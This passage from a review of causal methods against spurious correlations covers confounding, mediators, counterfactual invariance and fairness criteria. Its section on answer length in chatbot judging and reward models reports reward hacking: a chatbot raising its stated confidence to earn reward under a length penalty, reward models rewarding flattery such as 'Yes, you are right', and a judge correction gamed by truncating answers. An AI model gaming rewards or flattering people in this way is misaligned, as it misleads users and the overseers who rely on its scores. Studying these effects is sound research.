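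In a simulation of this kind, ordinary regression and invariant risk minimization both learned a relationship with the wrong sign. Adding summaries of each environment's features recovered the right sign, because the summaries indicated how the hidden confounder differed between environments. Adding a proxy for the confounder reduced the error further. In another simulation, adding more proxies kept reducing the error.

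These simulations show that hidden confounding can make extra features useful. But the environments differed only in the confounder, so the proxies' relationship to it stayed the same. Zuo and Wang's example shows what may happen when that relationship changes.

The evidence that hidden confounding explains the real results is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much several distributions varied between environments in eight datasets, and took the variation as a sign of hidden confounders. For seven of the datasets, they estimated that the environment adds about 2 to the information the features give about the label, which is impossible because a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit. Even correct estimates would not establish that hidden confounders were present, because the relation between the features and the label can change without one, as it does when one state changes its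 eligibility rules for food stamps.

They also present a theorem for hidden confounding. It equates the information a prediction carries about the label with the information the model's features carry within each environment, minus any that the prediction leaves out. They conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment, but the equation does not hold in general.

Suppose that 90% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another of the same size have a disease, because of a hidden risk factor that also slightly affects a symptom. If the symptom matches the disease almost perfectly, it carries nearly 1 bit of information about the disease across the two hospitals, but only about 0.47 bits within either one. The proof doesn't account for cases like this because it assumes that if conditioning on a variable opens a path, it must strengthen the overall dependence. Here,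 conditioning on the symptom opens a path between the disease and the hospital, but the symptom also nearly determines who has the disease, so knowing the hospital adds little information about it.

The practical advice may still be sound, and *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to follow it. The paper discusses predicting children's cognitive ability from participation in a social programme, when family socioeconomic status affects both. Nobody has recorded that status directly, but the training data include the father's occupation and family income as proxies.

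Their method first uses the proxies to learn how likely each hidden group, c, is for a given input. It then trains a separate predictor for each group and averages them:

P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c | X).

The separate predictors remain correct if only the group sizes change at deployment. The method estimates the new sizes from unlabelled inputs and adjusts P(c | X), much as a doctor adjusts a diagnosis for a change in prevalence.

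The model doesn't use the proxies after training, so a later change in how families report income can't affect its predictions. But the method assumes that the proxies are unrelated to the input within each hidden group, that some inputs clearly identify each group, and that no new group appears at deployment. A developer whose only useful input is the proxy itself can't use this method.

### Whether the tests were too easy

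Evidence against causal methods was already accumulating before the 16-task study. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared methods for handling new domains on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the earlier results. More recent results are similar. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), invariant risk minimization and ordinary training both averaged 62.2% on one set of images in new styles and differed by less than half a percentage point on two others.

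Critics reply that such tests leave the spurious correlations intact, so models aren't penalized for using them. Machlanski and colleagues found that some supposedly causal features were unstable, including place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had treated as causes of income. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either these features were wrongly classed as causes or unmeasured confounders were distorting the relationship. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt's study did not meet the conditions for the causal guarantee, so it does not show that the guarantee fails.

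Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, and say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues also object that the study didn't check whether the causal features were stable before using them. But if developers have to check stability first, knowing that a feature is a cause saves them little work, and they might as well keep any other feature that passes the check.

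Salaudeen and colleagues give a way to recognize tests that are too easy. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate after the shift, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If models gained accuracy from correlations that the shift reversed, models that did better in training would tend to do worse after the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues proved that the pattern disappears when a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, but they found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these included image datasets from DomainBed, which contains the three image sets on which invariant risk minimization tied with ordinary training.

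In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which higher training accuracy correlated with lower accuracy after the shift. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. The search looked for this pattern, so it is unsurprising that it found some examples, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as a few odd cases.

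Easy tests only partly explain the methods' poor record. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and then reversed them. When the correlation was extreme, ordinarily trained models did worse than chance, and methods designed for new domains did significantly better. But those methods fell well short of a model trained without the artificial correlation, and their advantage was not significant when the correlation was weaker.

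Nastl and Hardt have shown that keeping only the clear causes is a poor default for common kinds of tabular data, but their critics have shown that such data rarely include the shifts causal methods were designed to handle. Choosing only benchmarks in which spurious correlations break would create the opposite bias, because avoiding those correlations would look necessary everywhere. None of these studies measures how often spurious correlations break in deployed systems. A hospital deciding whether to use creatinine would learn more from its laboratory's record of changes to the test than from average accuracy across unrelated benchmarks.

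## Mediators and features that mix valid and unwanted influence

Some features affect the label only through another variable, unlike creatinine, which predicts anaemia without affecting it. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer tends to write a longer review, and readers may find it more helpful because it contains more detail. Length is then a mediator between sentiment (Z) and helpful votes (Y). A developer who removes everything that sentiment influences will also remove length, which predicts helpfulness for a sound reason.

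### What removing a mediator costs

Let M be the length of a review, Z the reviewer's enthusiasm, and N everything else that makes the review long, such as how many months the reviewer has worn the shoes:

M = Z + N

Y = M + e

Z, N and the noise e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses M as its prediction is wrong only by e, so its expected squared error is 1. A model restricted to N, the part of length that enthusiasm does not influence, is wrong by Z + e, so its error is 2. Giving every review the same prediction has an error of 3. Length can therefore reduce the error by 2, and removing the influence of enthusiasm halves that reduction.

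Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what changes at deployment.

| Change at deployment | Error using M | Error using N | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | M |
| Average enthusiasm moves by δ | 1 | 2 + δ² | M |
| Enthusiasm stops affecting length | 1 | 1 | equal |
| Readers value length only c times as much | 1 + 2(1 − c)² | 1 + c² + (1 − c)² | N if c is below 1/2 |
| Enthusiasm adds filler, kZ, that readers ignore | 1 + k² | 2 | N if k is above 1 |

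A change in reviewers' enthusiasm is a reason to keep length, because the change affects the votes through the path S → Z → M → Y. Conditioning on M closes this path, but conditioning on N does not. Removing the influence of enthusiasm helps only if length becomes a much worse guide to helpfulness. That could happen if readers cared less than half as much about length as before, or if a site began to pay enthusiastic reviewers by the word and they added more filler than useful detail.

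### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose that readers also simply like positive reviews, so that Y = M + 0.5Z + e. Enthusiasm now affects votes in two ways, and there are three effects to distinguish:

- **Total effect:** how much votes change if enthusiasm rises by 1 and length changes with it. Here it is 1.5.
- **Direct effect:** how much votes change if enthusiasm rises by 1 and length stays the same. Here it is 0.5.
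- **Indirect effect:** how much votes change if enthusiasm stays the same but length changes as if enthusiasm had risen by 1. Here it is 1.

An instruction to "remove the influence of Z" could therefore mean several things, with very different costs.

| Influence removed | Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5Z + N | 1 |
| Direct only | Z + N | 1.25 |
| Indirect only | 0.5Z + N | 2 |
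| Both | N | 3.25 |

Deleting the sentiment score from the model's inputs does not do any of these exactly. A model trained on length alone gives length a weight of 1.25 rather than 1 because longer reviews tend to be more positive. Some of the direct effect therefore remains. To remove all of it, the developer can train the model on both length and sentiment, then hold sentiment at its average when making predictions.

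### Which paths to keep

One answer is to treat mediators as unwanted unless there is a reason to keep them. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) take this position in *DISCO* for anti-causal tasks, where the mediator, such as a chest drain, lies between the label and the input. Their method penalizes a model when its predictions depend on any listed bias, given the label. The list includes both mediators and confounders, and they conclude there is no need to distinguish the two.

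That conclusion follows from assuming that only the remaining path from label to input is reliable. Their experiment with a mediator makes the same assumption. They generated images of two blobs, one linked to the label through the path they wanted to keep and the other acting as a spurious mediator. On test images where the mediator no longer predicted the label, an ordinarily trained network explained 28% of the variance in the label, and one trained with their penalty explained 76%. This shows that the penalty can remove a mediator's influence when the mediator no longer predicts the label, but not that mediators usually stop being predictive.

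Kavak and colleagues accept that many mediators carry useful information, and they let developers take the stable ones off the list. Their main disagreement with researchers who would keep any stable path is therefore about what to do when nobody knows whether a path is stable.

A default of penalizing mediators is hard to apply consistently, because whether a path has a mediator depends on how much detail the graph includes. Pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray by filling part of the lung with fluid. If a hospital records the amount of fluid, it becomes a mediator, and penalizing it would remove the sign that doctors look for. If the hospital doesn't record it, the same path counts as direct and the model may use it. It makes more sense to judge each path by whether the expected changes would disturb it.

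A stable path may still be unacceptable to use, though, as with the online comments that mention minoritized groups. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the path would still exist there. For example, if doctors have historically underdiagnosed one group, the path that underdiagnosis created would not exist in the unbiased setting, so a model should not learn it.

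Their test turns a question about fairness into one about distribution shift, but someone still has to decide what an unbiased setting looks like. Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, and women earn less because employers discriminate against them. The path sex → income → repayment would weaken in a world without discrimination, but the bank will use its model in the present world, where lower income makes repayment harder. Whether the bank may rely on income is an ethical and legal question, and the answer could differ between a mortgage and a student grant.

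### Length in the judging of chatbots

Developers often compare chatbots by asking another language model to judge their answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, gives 805 instructions to the chatbot and to a fixed baseline model. A chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

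They treat length as an undesirable mediator between the choice of chatbot and the judge's preference. In the review example, the path through length was the one worth keeping. Here they try to remove it and keep everything else, by asking what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ).

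The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes extra length matter less as the difference grows. The last term allows for the instruction's difficulty, γ. With ΔL set to zero after fitting the weights, and the resulting probabilities averaged over all the instructions, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts.

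This estimates a direct effect, but the regression doesn't show why longer answers win. If they win because they contain more correct information, φ includes the value of that information, and setting ΔL to zero removes it along with the judge's preference for padding. The remaining disadvantage of concise answers could mean that they left out something useful or that the correction was incomplete. Dubois and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption to compare answers as if they had the same length.

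They support the correction by comparing AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With the correction, the rank correlation between the two across 38 chatbots rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the users may have their own bias towards length. The result suggests that the judge overvalued length compared with users, not that length has no value.

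The regression also needs enough variation to separate length from quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this requires every chatbot to produce some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether they do. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% because it attributed the poor quality of the cut answers to their length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

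### When length reflects real quality

Answer length raises the same problem in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. These models learn from human preferences to score answers. Several papers assume that length should not matter to the score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls it a spurious feature in mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses causal penalties to reduce the influence of length, and reports that stronger penalties made reward models rank shorter answers higher. But a reward model that had become biased against length would also rank shorter answers higher.

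That kind of overcorrection does occur. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer. The original correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. An older model favoured the wordy answers. However, several newer models, whose developers had tried to eliminate the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy.

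Fein and colleagues want length to have no effect on the score when correctness stays the same. This removes the direct effect of length but keeps any effect that passes through correctness, so scores may still correlate with length overall. Mathematics suits this test because a writer can lengthen a solution without making it any more correct. In a medical explanation or a travel plan, the extra words may themselves make the answer better.

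Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe an answer's length as partly informative about its quality. A longer answer may be more comprehensive, but length also goes along with hedging, flattery and padding. They distinguish two ways a length penalty can overcorrect. It can be too large, in which case reducing it solves the problem, or it can remove information about quality, which changing the penalty's size generally doesn't fix.

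They then trained a small chatbot with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused no such decline in accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues think the chatbot replaced length with confidence as a way to earn reward. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from this replacement and how much from leaving out useful content.

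A correlation of zero between length and reward also doesn't prove that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that had cut the average size of this correlation across AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones. On the mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers.

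Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reject the assumption that people always prefer longer answers and propose an adaptive correction instead of a uniform length penalty. They report that it reduced unnecessary verbosity and improved the answers overall. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, train reward models on pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from wordiness. These pairs supply information that ordinary preference data lack, if whoever writes them can change the length without changing the content.

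### Features that do not split

In the review example, a developer who knows M and Z can recover N by subtraction, because the two influences on length are additive. Other features depend on the label and Z jointly, so subtraction doesn't work. Suppose a model has to tell hares from rabbits by fur colour, where Y is the species and Z is the habitat. Hares are white in snowy places and brown elsewhere, rabbits are brown everywhere, and half of each species live in snow.

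White fur always indicates a hare. In snow, brown fur indicates a rabbit, but elsewhere it doesn't help identify the species. No part of the colour depends on the species alone. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example from film reviews, in which an actor tends to appear in good comedies but bad films of other genres, so the actor's name is a good or bad sign depending on the genre.

Requiring the model's predictions not to change with habitat would make fur colour useless. The same hare would be white in snow and brown elsewhere, so the model would have to make the same prediction for both colours, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. Counterfactual invariance, the formal version of this requirement, discards mixed features in general.

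Kavak and colleagues' condition is weaker because it only requires predictions for each species to follow the same distribution in every habitat. Puli and colleagues objected in 2021 that such conditions are too restrictive, since the best internal representation may need to depend on Z. Kavak and colleagues reply that they constrain only the final prediction, so the model can still use Z internally to interpret the input. This helps in some cases, but not with the hares. The two species look identical away from snow, so the model must give them the same predictions there. To keep the distribution of predictions for each species the same in both habitats, the model would have to stop telling the species apart in snow too.

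A better solution is to give the model the habitat as well as the colour. Together, they show with certainty that a brown animal in snow is a rabbit, whereas colour alone gives a probability of 67%. If 90% of both species lived in snow, the correct probability from colour alone would rise to 91%, but the predictions from colour and habitat together would not change. If the species might also move to different habitats, the developer can apply the formula from the aspirin example, so that the model uses habitat only to interpret the colour.

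### Diseases that look different in two groups

Presentation disparities create mixed features in medicine because the visible signs of a disease also depend on the patient's group. When the difference is biological, as with breast cancer in men and women, Jones and colleagues consider ordinary training appropriate. If the model can't reliably infer the group from the image, developers can provide the group as an input or train a separate model for each group. Separate models need enough patients in each group, which is a serious obstacle for breast cancer in men.

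Equal performance may be the wrong goal in such cases, since the disease may be harder to see in one group. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, a model detects 90% of cancers in patients with less dense breast tissue and 70% in patients with denser tissue. If the images contain no further information about cancer in the second group, equalizing the detection rates without changing the false-alarm rate requires missing more cancers in the first group.

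Adversarial training, a common way to remove group information, trains a model so that a second network can't identify the group from the model's internal representation. In one test on small photographs, some of which the researchers had turned grey, this method made classification worse. Jones and colleagues suggest that removing the colour had also changed how the objects looked, so the method could not fully separate colour from the objects' appearance. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar failure in a method for removing texture from image models. The method's representation of texture also contained information about the images' content, and accuracy fell when the method removed both.

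The hardest case is a difference that developers expect to disappear. Jones and colleagues describe two places that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the disease looks more advanced in one than in the other. A model trained on these scans can learn to use marks left by each place's scanner to interpret them, and will make mistakes if the referral policies change. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data. Here, that could mean scanning some patients at the same stage in both places, or recording how long each patient has had symptoms, which a doctor can find out before diagnosis.

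## Counterfactual invariance and the independence it implies in each graph

A developer who decides to remove a feature's influence needs an exact statement of what the model must no longer do. Veitch and colleagues supply a strict one. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything that Z does not affect had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

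f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases that have probability zero.

Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find a shoe review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. A tester can change "Great shoes, true to size" to "Bad shoes, true to size" and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model responds to sentiment words. But the model may respond to sentiment in other ways that this test misses, because X(z) is the review the same person would have written if they had disliked the shoes. That review might also be shorter, and swapping one adjective doesn't test the effect of length.

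Ordinary data can't show whether a model meets the definition, because each reviewer either liked the shoes or didn't, and wrote one review. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because each also exists in only one version. Writing the other version can be hard too. *Beyond Reward Hacking* gives the example of a chatbot's answer of length 100, where it is unclear what the same answer would look like at length 50.

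Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that an invariant predictor can depend only on the part of the input that Z does not influence, which we can call N. They prove that N exists whenever Z is discrete, although it may contain nothing useful. If the causal graph implies that N is independent of Z, then the predictions of every invariant model must also be independent of Z, which we can test with ordinary data.

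### Reading the conditions off the graph

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given". Let C be an unobserved common cause of Y and Z, and let R indicate whether an example enters the dataset. The independence condition depends on the path that joins N to Z.

| Task | Why Y and Z correlate | Path between N and Z | Condition on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding | N ← Y ← C → Z | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
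| Anti-causal | Selection | N ← Y → R ← Z | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| Causal | Confounding | N → Y ← C → Z | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | Selection | N → Y → R ← Z | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

Predicting a film's star rating from a review is anti-causal. The rating may correlate with genre because fans of romantic comedies rate every film generously, or because the dataset leaves out mediocre horror films. In either case, the parts of the text that reflect the rating also carry some information about genre. They carry none among reviews with the same rating, because the rating (Y) is the middle of a chain or a fork, and conditioning on it closes the path between genre and those parts of the text.

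Predicting a review's helpful votes (Y) from its text is prediction in the causal direction, because the text affects the votes. If product type affects both sentiment (Z) and votes, Y is a collider, so N and Z are independent but become dependent after conditioning on Y. For example, if book buyers vote generously and tend to write positive reviews, then among reviews with many votes, a dull one is more likely to be about a book and therefore more likely to be positive. Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would thus create a correlation between N and Z that invariance does not require a model to avoid.

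Selection changes the condition for a causal task. Suppose a site archives only reviews that are positive or that readers found helpful. This selection conditions on the collider R, which opens the path between N and Z, and conditioning on Y closes it. Conditioning on Y suffices only if Y and Z have no common cause and their association is purely spurious, meaning that once we know Z, N is enough to predict Y. If sentiment also affected votes through the length of the review, Y would be a collider on that path, and conditioning on Y would open it. The theorem gives no condition for a causal task with both confounding and selection.

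Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, derive the same conditions from a single rule that extends to larger graphs. The rule is that an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z given any valid adjustment set. Such a set blocks every non-causal path from Z to the prediction and contains no variable on a causal path between them, nor any effect of such a variable.

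Their rule helps when N and Z share a cause, a case that Veitch and colleagues acknowledge their graphs don't allow. Suppose that older reviewers watch more war films and also write in a different style. Genre doesn't affect their style, so an invariant model may use style, but style still correlates with genre among reviews with the same rating. Requiring independence given the rating alone would discourage the model from using style. If the dataset records age, the developer can require independence given both rating and age.

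### Why the two conditions conflict

A hypothetical anti-causal task has 1,000 examples, half with Z = 1. The label is 1 for 70% of the examples with Z = 1 and 30% of those with Z = 0. N agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the model predicts whatever N indicates. The table counts the examples for which the model predicts 1.

| Anti-causal task | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 280 of 350 (80%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |
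| Z = 0 | 120 of 150 (80%) | 70 of 350 (20%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

The model ignores Z, and its predictions are independent of Z given Y. They are not independent of Z overall, because Y = 1 is more common when Z = 1. Suppose the developer still requires the model to predict 1 equally often in both groups. Switching 60 predictions from 1 to 0 where Z = 1, and 60 from 0 to 1 where Z = 0, would meet this requirement. If there is no way to tell which predictions are wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to about 70%. The direction of each switch also depends on Z, so imposing the wrong condition makes the model less invariant to Z.

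Now take a causal task with the same number of examples as before for each combination of Y and Z. Let N be 1 for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. The chance of a helpful vote is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if N = 1 and another 40 if the product is a book. For simplicity, suppose all book reviews are positive and all others are negative. The model again predicts whatever N indicates.

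| Causal task with confounding | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 225 of 350 (64%) | 25 of 150 (17%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Z = 0 | 125 of 150 (83%) | 125 of 350 (36%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

This model also ignores Z, but it meets only the condition that the first one failed. When the label Y and Z each take two values, predictions can satisfy both conditions only if Y and Z are uncorrelated or the predictions carry no information about Y. The correlation between Y and Z is the same in both tables, so the developer can't determine which condition to use by measuring it.

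A mistaken graph may explain a puzzling result in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which applies counterfactual invariance to reward models. In its graph, features such as flattery directly bias people's preferences, which implies the unconditional requirement f(X) ⊥ Z. But in one experiment, the researchers created the bias by adding "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. The label therefore influenced which answer got the phrase, giving the path N → Y → Z, which is blocked only when we condition on Y.

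The results fit this second graph. With ordinary training, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. A penalty based on unconditional independence reduced this to 63%, and one based on independence given the label reduced it to 20%.

### What invariance guarantees

Veitch and colleagues' guarantee covers changes in the distribution of the confounder or in the rule for selecting examples. For example, books might be rare in training and common at deployment, or a model trained on widely reviewed films might be used to rate all films. The causal mechanisms and P(Y) must stay the same.

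Under these shifts, among invariant predictors, the one with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss at deployment. The result applies to squared error and to log loss, and the developer needs no data from the new setting. It holds for anti-causal tasks, and for causal tasks with selection, no confounding and a purely spurious association. Causal tasks with confounding need an extra assumption.

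The proof works by showing that the best prediction from N does not change. In an anti-causal task,

P(Y | N) ∝ P(N | Y) P(Y),

and the shift leaves both terms on the right alone. If P(Y) did change, the best prediction would change with it, as it did for pneumonia in a winter outbreak.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) raises the same issue for invariant risk minimization, noting that a strict invariance requirement may stop a classifier from adapting to a new prevalence. A developer who can estimate the new prevalence can correct the classifier's probabilities afterwards. But holding P(Y) fixed also excludes many ordinary population shifts, such as the move to a retirement town.

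For a causal task with confounding, the association must again be purely spurious, there must be no selection, and the effects of N and the confounder must add up:

Y = g(N) + h(C) + noise.

The best prediction from N is then g(N) plus the average of h(C), and that average stays the same when P(Y) is fixed. Suppose a site trains its model on reviews of books, which have upbeat reviewers and generous voters, and clothing, which has gloomy reviewers and stingy voters. It then uses the model on music, which has upbeat reviewers and stingy voters, and tools, which have gloomy reviewers and generous voters. If each category makes up half of its dataset, the correlation between sentiment and votes reverses, but average generosity stays the same. A useful detail still raises the chance of a helpful vote by the same amount in both datasets.

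Without additivity, the relation between N and Y can depend on the confounder. For example, cookbook buyers might prefer long descriptions, while sock buyers prefer short ones. A model trained mostly on cookbooks would learn the wrong relation for socks, and no method could recover the correct relation from the training data alone.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to datasets pooled from several sources, with the source as Z. In one example, a model looks for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site first supplies notes chosen because they were likely to mention drug abuse, and later supplies ordinary notes. Tan and colleagues prove that an invariant model's expected loss stays constant when P(Y|Z) changes but P(Y) does not.

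That condition excludes their example if the other site stays the same, because mentions of drug abuse then become rarer overall. It could hold in another example, where discussions of end-of-life care become rarer at one source and more common at another. For causal tasks, their result also assumes that changing the source would not change the label, but this is hard to reconcile with the arrow from source to label in their graph.

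### When the invariant predictor is the safest

The guarantee applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors. Veitch and colleagues prove a stronger result for purely spurious associations under the same conditions, as long as every value of Z in the training data occurs with more than one label. The best invariant predictor then also has the lowest worst-case loss of all predictors across the shifts that the guarantee covers.

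This is because the family includes reversals. A model that gains from using Z when positive reviews tend to be helpful will do worse for using it when a different selection rule makes them tend to be unhelpful. If every positive review in training were helpful, no selection rule could produce that reversal, because there would be no unhelpful positive reviews to select. A developer who considers such reversals impossible for other reasons can't use this result to justify dropping Z.

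When the association is not purely spurious, the invariant predictor may not be the safest, because it discards everything that Z influences, including information that helps in every setting. Veitch and colleagues show this with an input that equals 1 only when Y and Z both equal 1. White fur in the earlier example is similar, since an animal is white only if it is a hare and lives in snow.

An invariant model must ignore fur colour and give every animal a 50% chance of being a hare, so its log loss is 0.693. A model that gives white animals a 100% chance and brown animals a 50% chance has a loss of 0 on white animals and 0.693 on brown ones. If half of the hares live in snow, its average loss is 0.520. Its loss is lower than the invariant model's wherever there are white hares, and the same where there are none.

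### Passing the test without being invariant

The independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues point out that the conditions concern distributions, whereas the definition concerns each example. Fawkes and Evans show that a predictor can satisfy the conditions and still be as far from counterfactually invariant as possible.

Suppose a model predicts "helpful" whenever a review mentions price, and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones mention price. Its predictions are then independent of sentiment. There could be four kinds of reviewers: those who always mention price, those who never do, those who mention it only when pleased ("a bargain"), and those who mention it only when annoyed ("a rip-off"). The table gives three mixtures that would produce the same data.

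| Always | Never | Only when pleased | Only when annoyed | Predictions that a change of sentiment would alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Fawkes and Evans use this kind of construction in their proof. The data determine how often the model predicts each outcome at each value of Z, but leave one number free. As that number varies, the share of predictions that would stay the same if Z changed ranges from none to all. They then generate every other variable independently, so every testable independence also holds. Therefore, no set of independences bounds how far a predictor is from invariance.

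However, the share of reviews the model calls helpful can limit how many of its predictions would change with the sentiment. If it called only 5% of positive reviews and 5% of negative reviews helpful, changing the sentiment could alter at most 10% of its predictions. This bound follows from Fawkes and Evans's formula, but it is of little use when the model predicts the two outcomes about equally often.

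Kavak and colleagues prove that, under their graph, independence given the label implies that certain counterfactual effects are zero. The two results are compatible because these effects are averages over a population. In the last row of the table, changing the sentiment would change half of the predictions from "helpful" to "unhelpful" and the other half from "unhelpful" to "helpful", so the average effect of sentiment is zero.

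Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses only variables that Z doesn't affect. If Z affects every input variable, only a constant prediction is invariant. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if someone picked the model's probabilities at random from a continuous range.

Real mechanisms are not random in that way. A metal token, for example, changes one corner of an X-ray and leaves the lung pixels unchanged. If the whole image is one variable, the token affects it, and a predictor that uses only the lung pixels is one of the rare exceptions, but if each pixel is a separate variable, the token doesn't affect the lung at all. The result is therefore a more serious concern for features such as sentiment or age, whose effects spread through the input, than for a mark in the corner.

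*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) studies another approach, in anti-causal tasks. An editor, usually another language model, rewrites each text once for every value of Z, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the original model's predictions on the rewritten texts. If the edits change only Z, and the weights don't depend on the value of Z in the original text, this average is invariant to Z by construction.

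Matton and colleagues prove that the best weights are the probabilities of each value of Z given the content related to the label. In the earlier worked example, where the core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time and Z agreed with it 90% of the time, suppose that the core feature indicates Y = 1. The model gives Y = 1 a probability of 97.3% if Z agrees and 30.8% if it doesn't. Z agrees with the core feature 74% of the time in training, so the weighted average is

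0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 ≈ 0.80,

which is the probability that the core feature justifies by itself. Equal weights would give 64%. They still rank cases correctly, but the probabilities are wrong. The method depends on the quality of the edits, because an editor that changes a review's adjectives but not its length leaves part of the influence of sentiment in place.

### Informative features that change nothing

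Neither these conditions nor correlations between words and labels show which features a model should be invariant to. Matt Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word's correlation with the label and its effect on the label can each occur without the other.

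Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive, compared with 20% of sushi reviews. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment. But intervening to change "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive.

Conversely, suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four phrases: "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Half of the phrases with "wasn't" are positive, as are half of those with "delicious", so neither word predicts sentiment by itself. Yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. A developer who looked for words that correlate with the label would suspect "pizza" and overlook these words, which determine the sentiment.

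Eisenstein expects correlations like the one with pizza to be less robust, because the frequency of topics and opinions varies more between settings than the meanings of words do. That presumption is reasonable, but people in the new setting may like pizza just as much. He concludes that separating harmful correlations from harmless ones requires knowledge of the task.

### The same conditions in debates about fairness

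When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Veitch and colleagues point out that the two independence conditions also have names in fairness research. Demographic parity is f(X) ⊥ Z, which for a yes-or-no decision means that every group has the same rate of positive decisions. Equalized odds is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that the rate is the same across groups among people with the same true label.

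These criteria usually conflict, as the two tables above show. Veitch and colleagues suggest that a developer could start from counterfactual fairness and use the causal graph to choose which criterion to apply, but they leave open whether that is ethically sound.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the correspondence to calibration. A predictor is calibrated across groups if people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. The table gives the paper's examples, which all assume a purely spurious association.

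| Source of the bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Disease and socioeconomic status both affect who has laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
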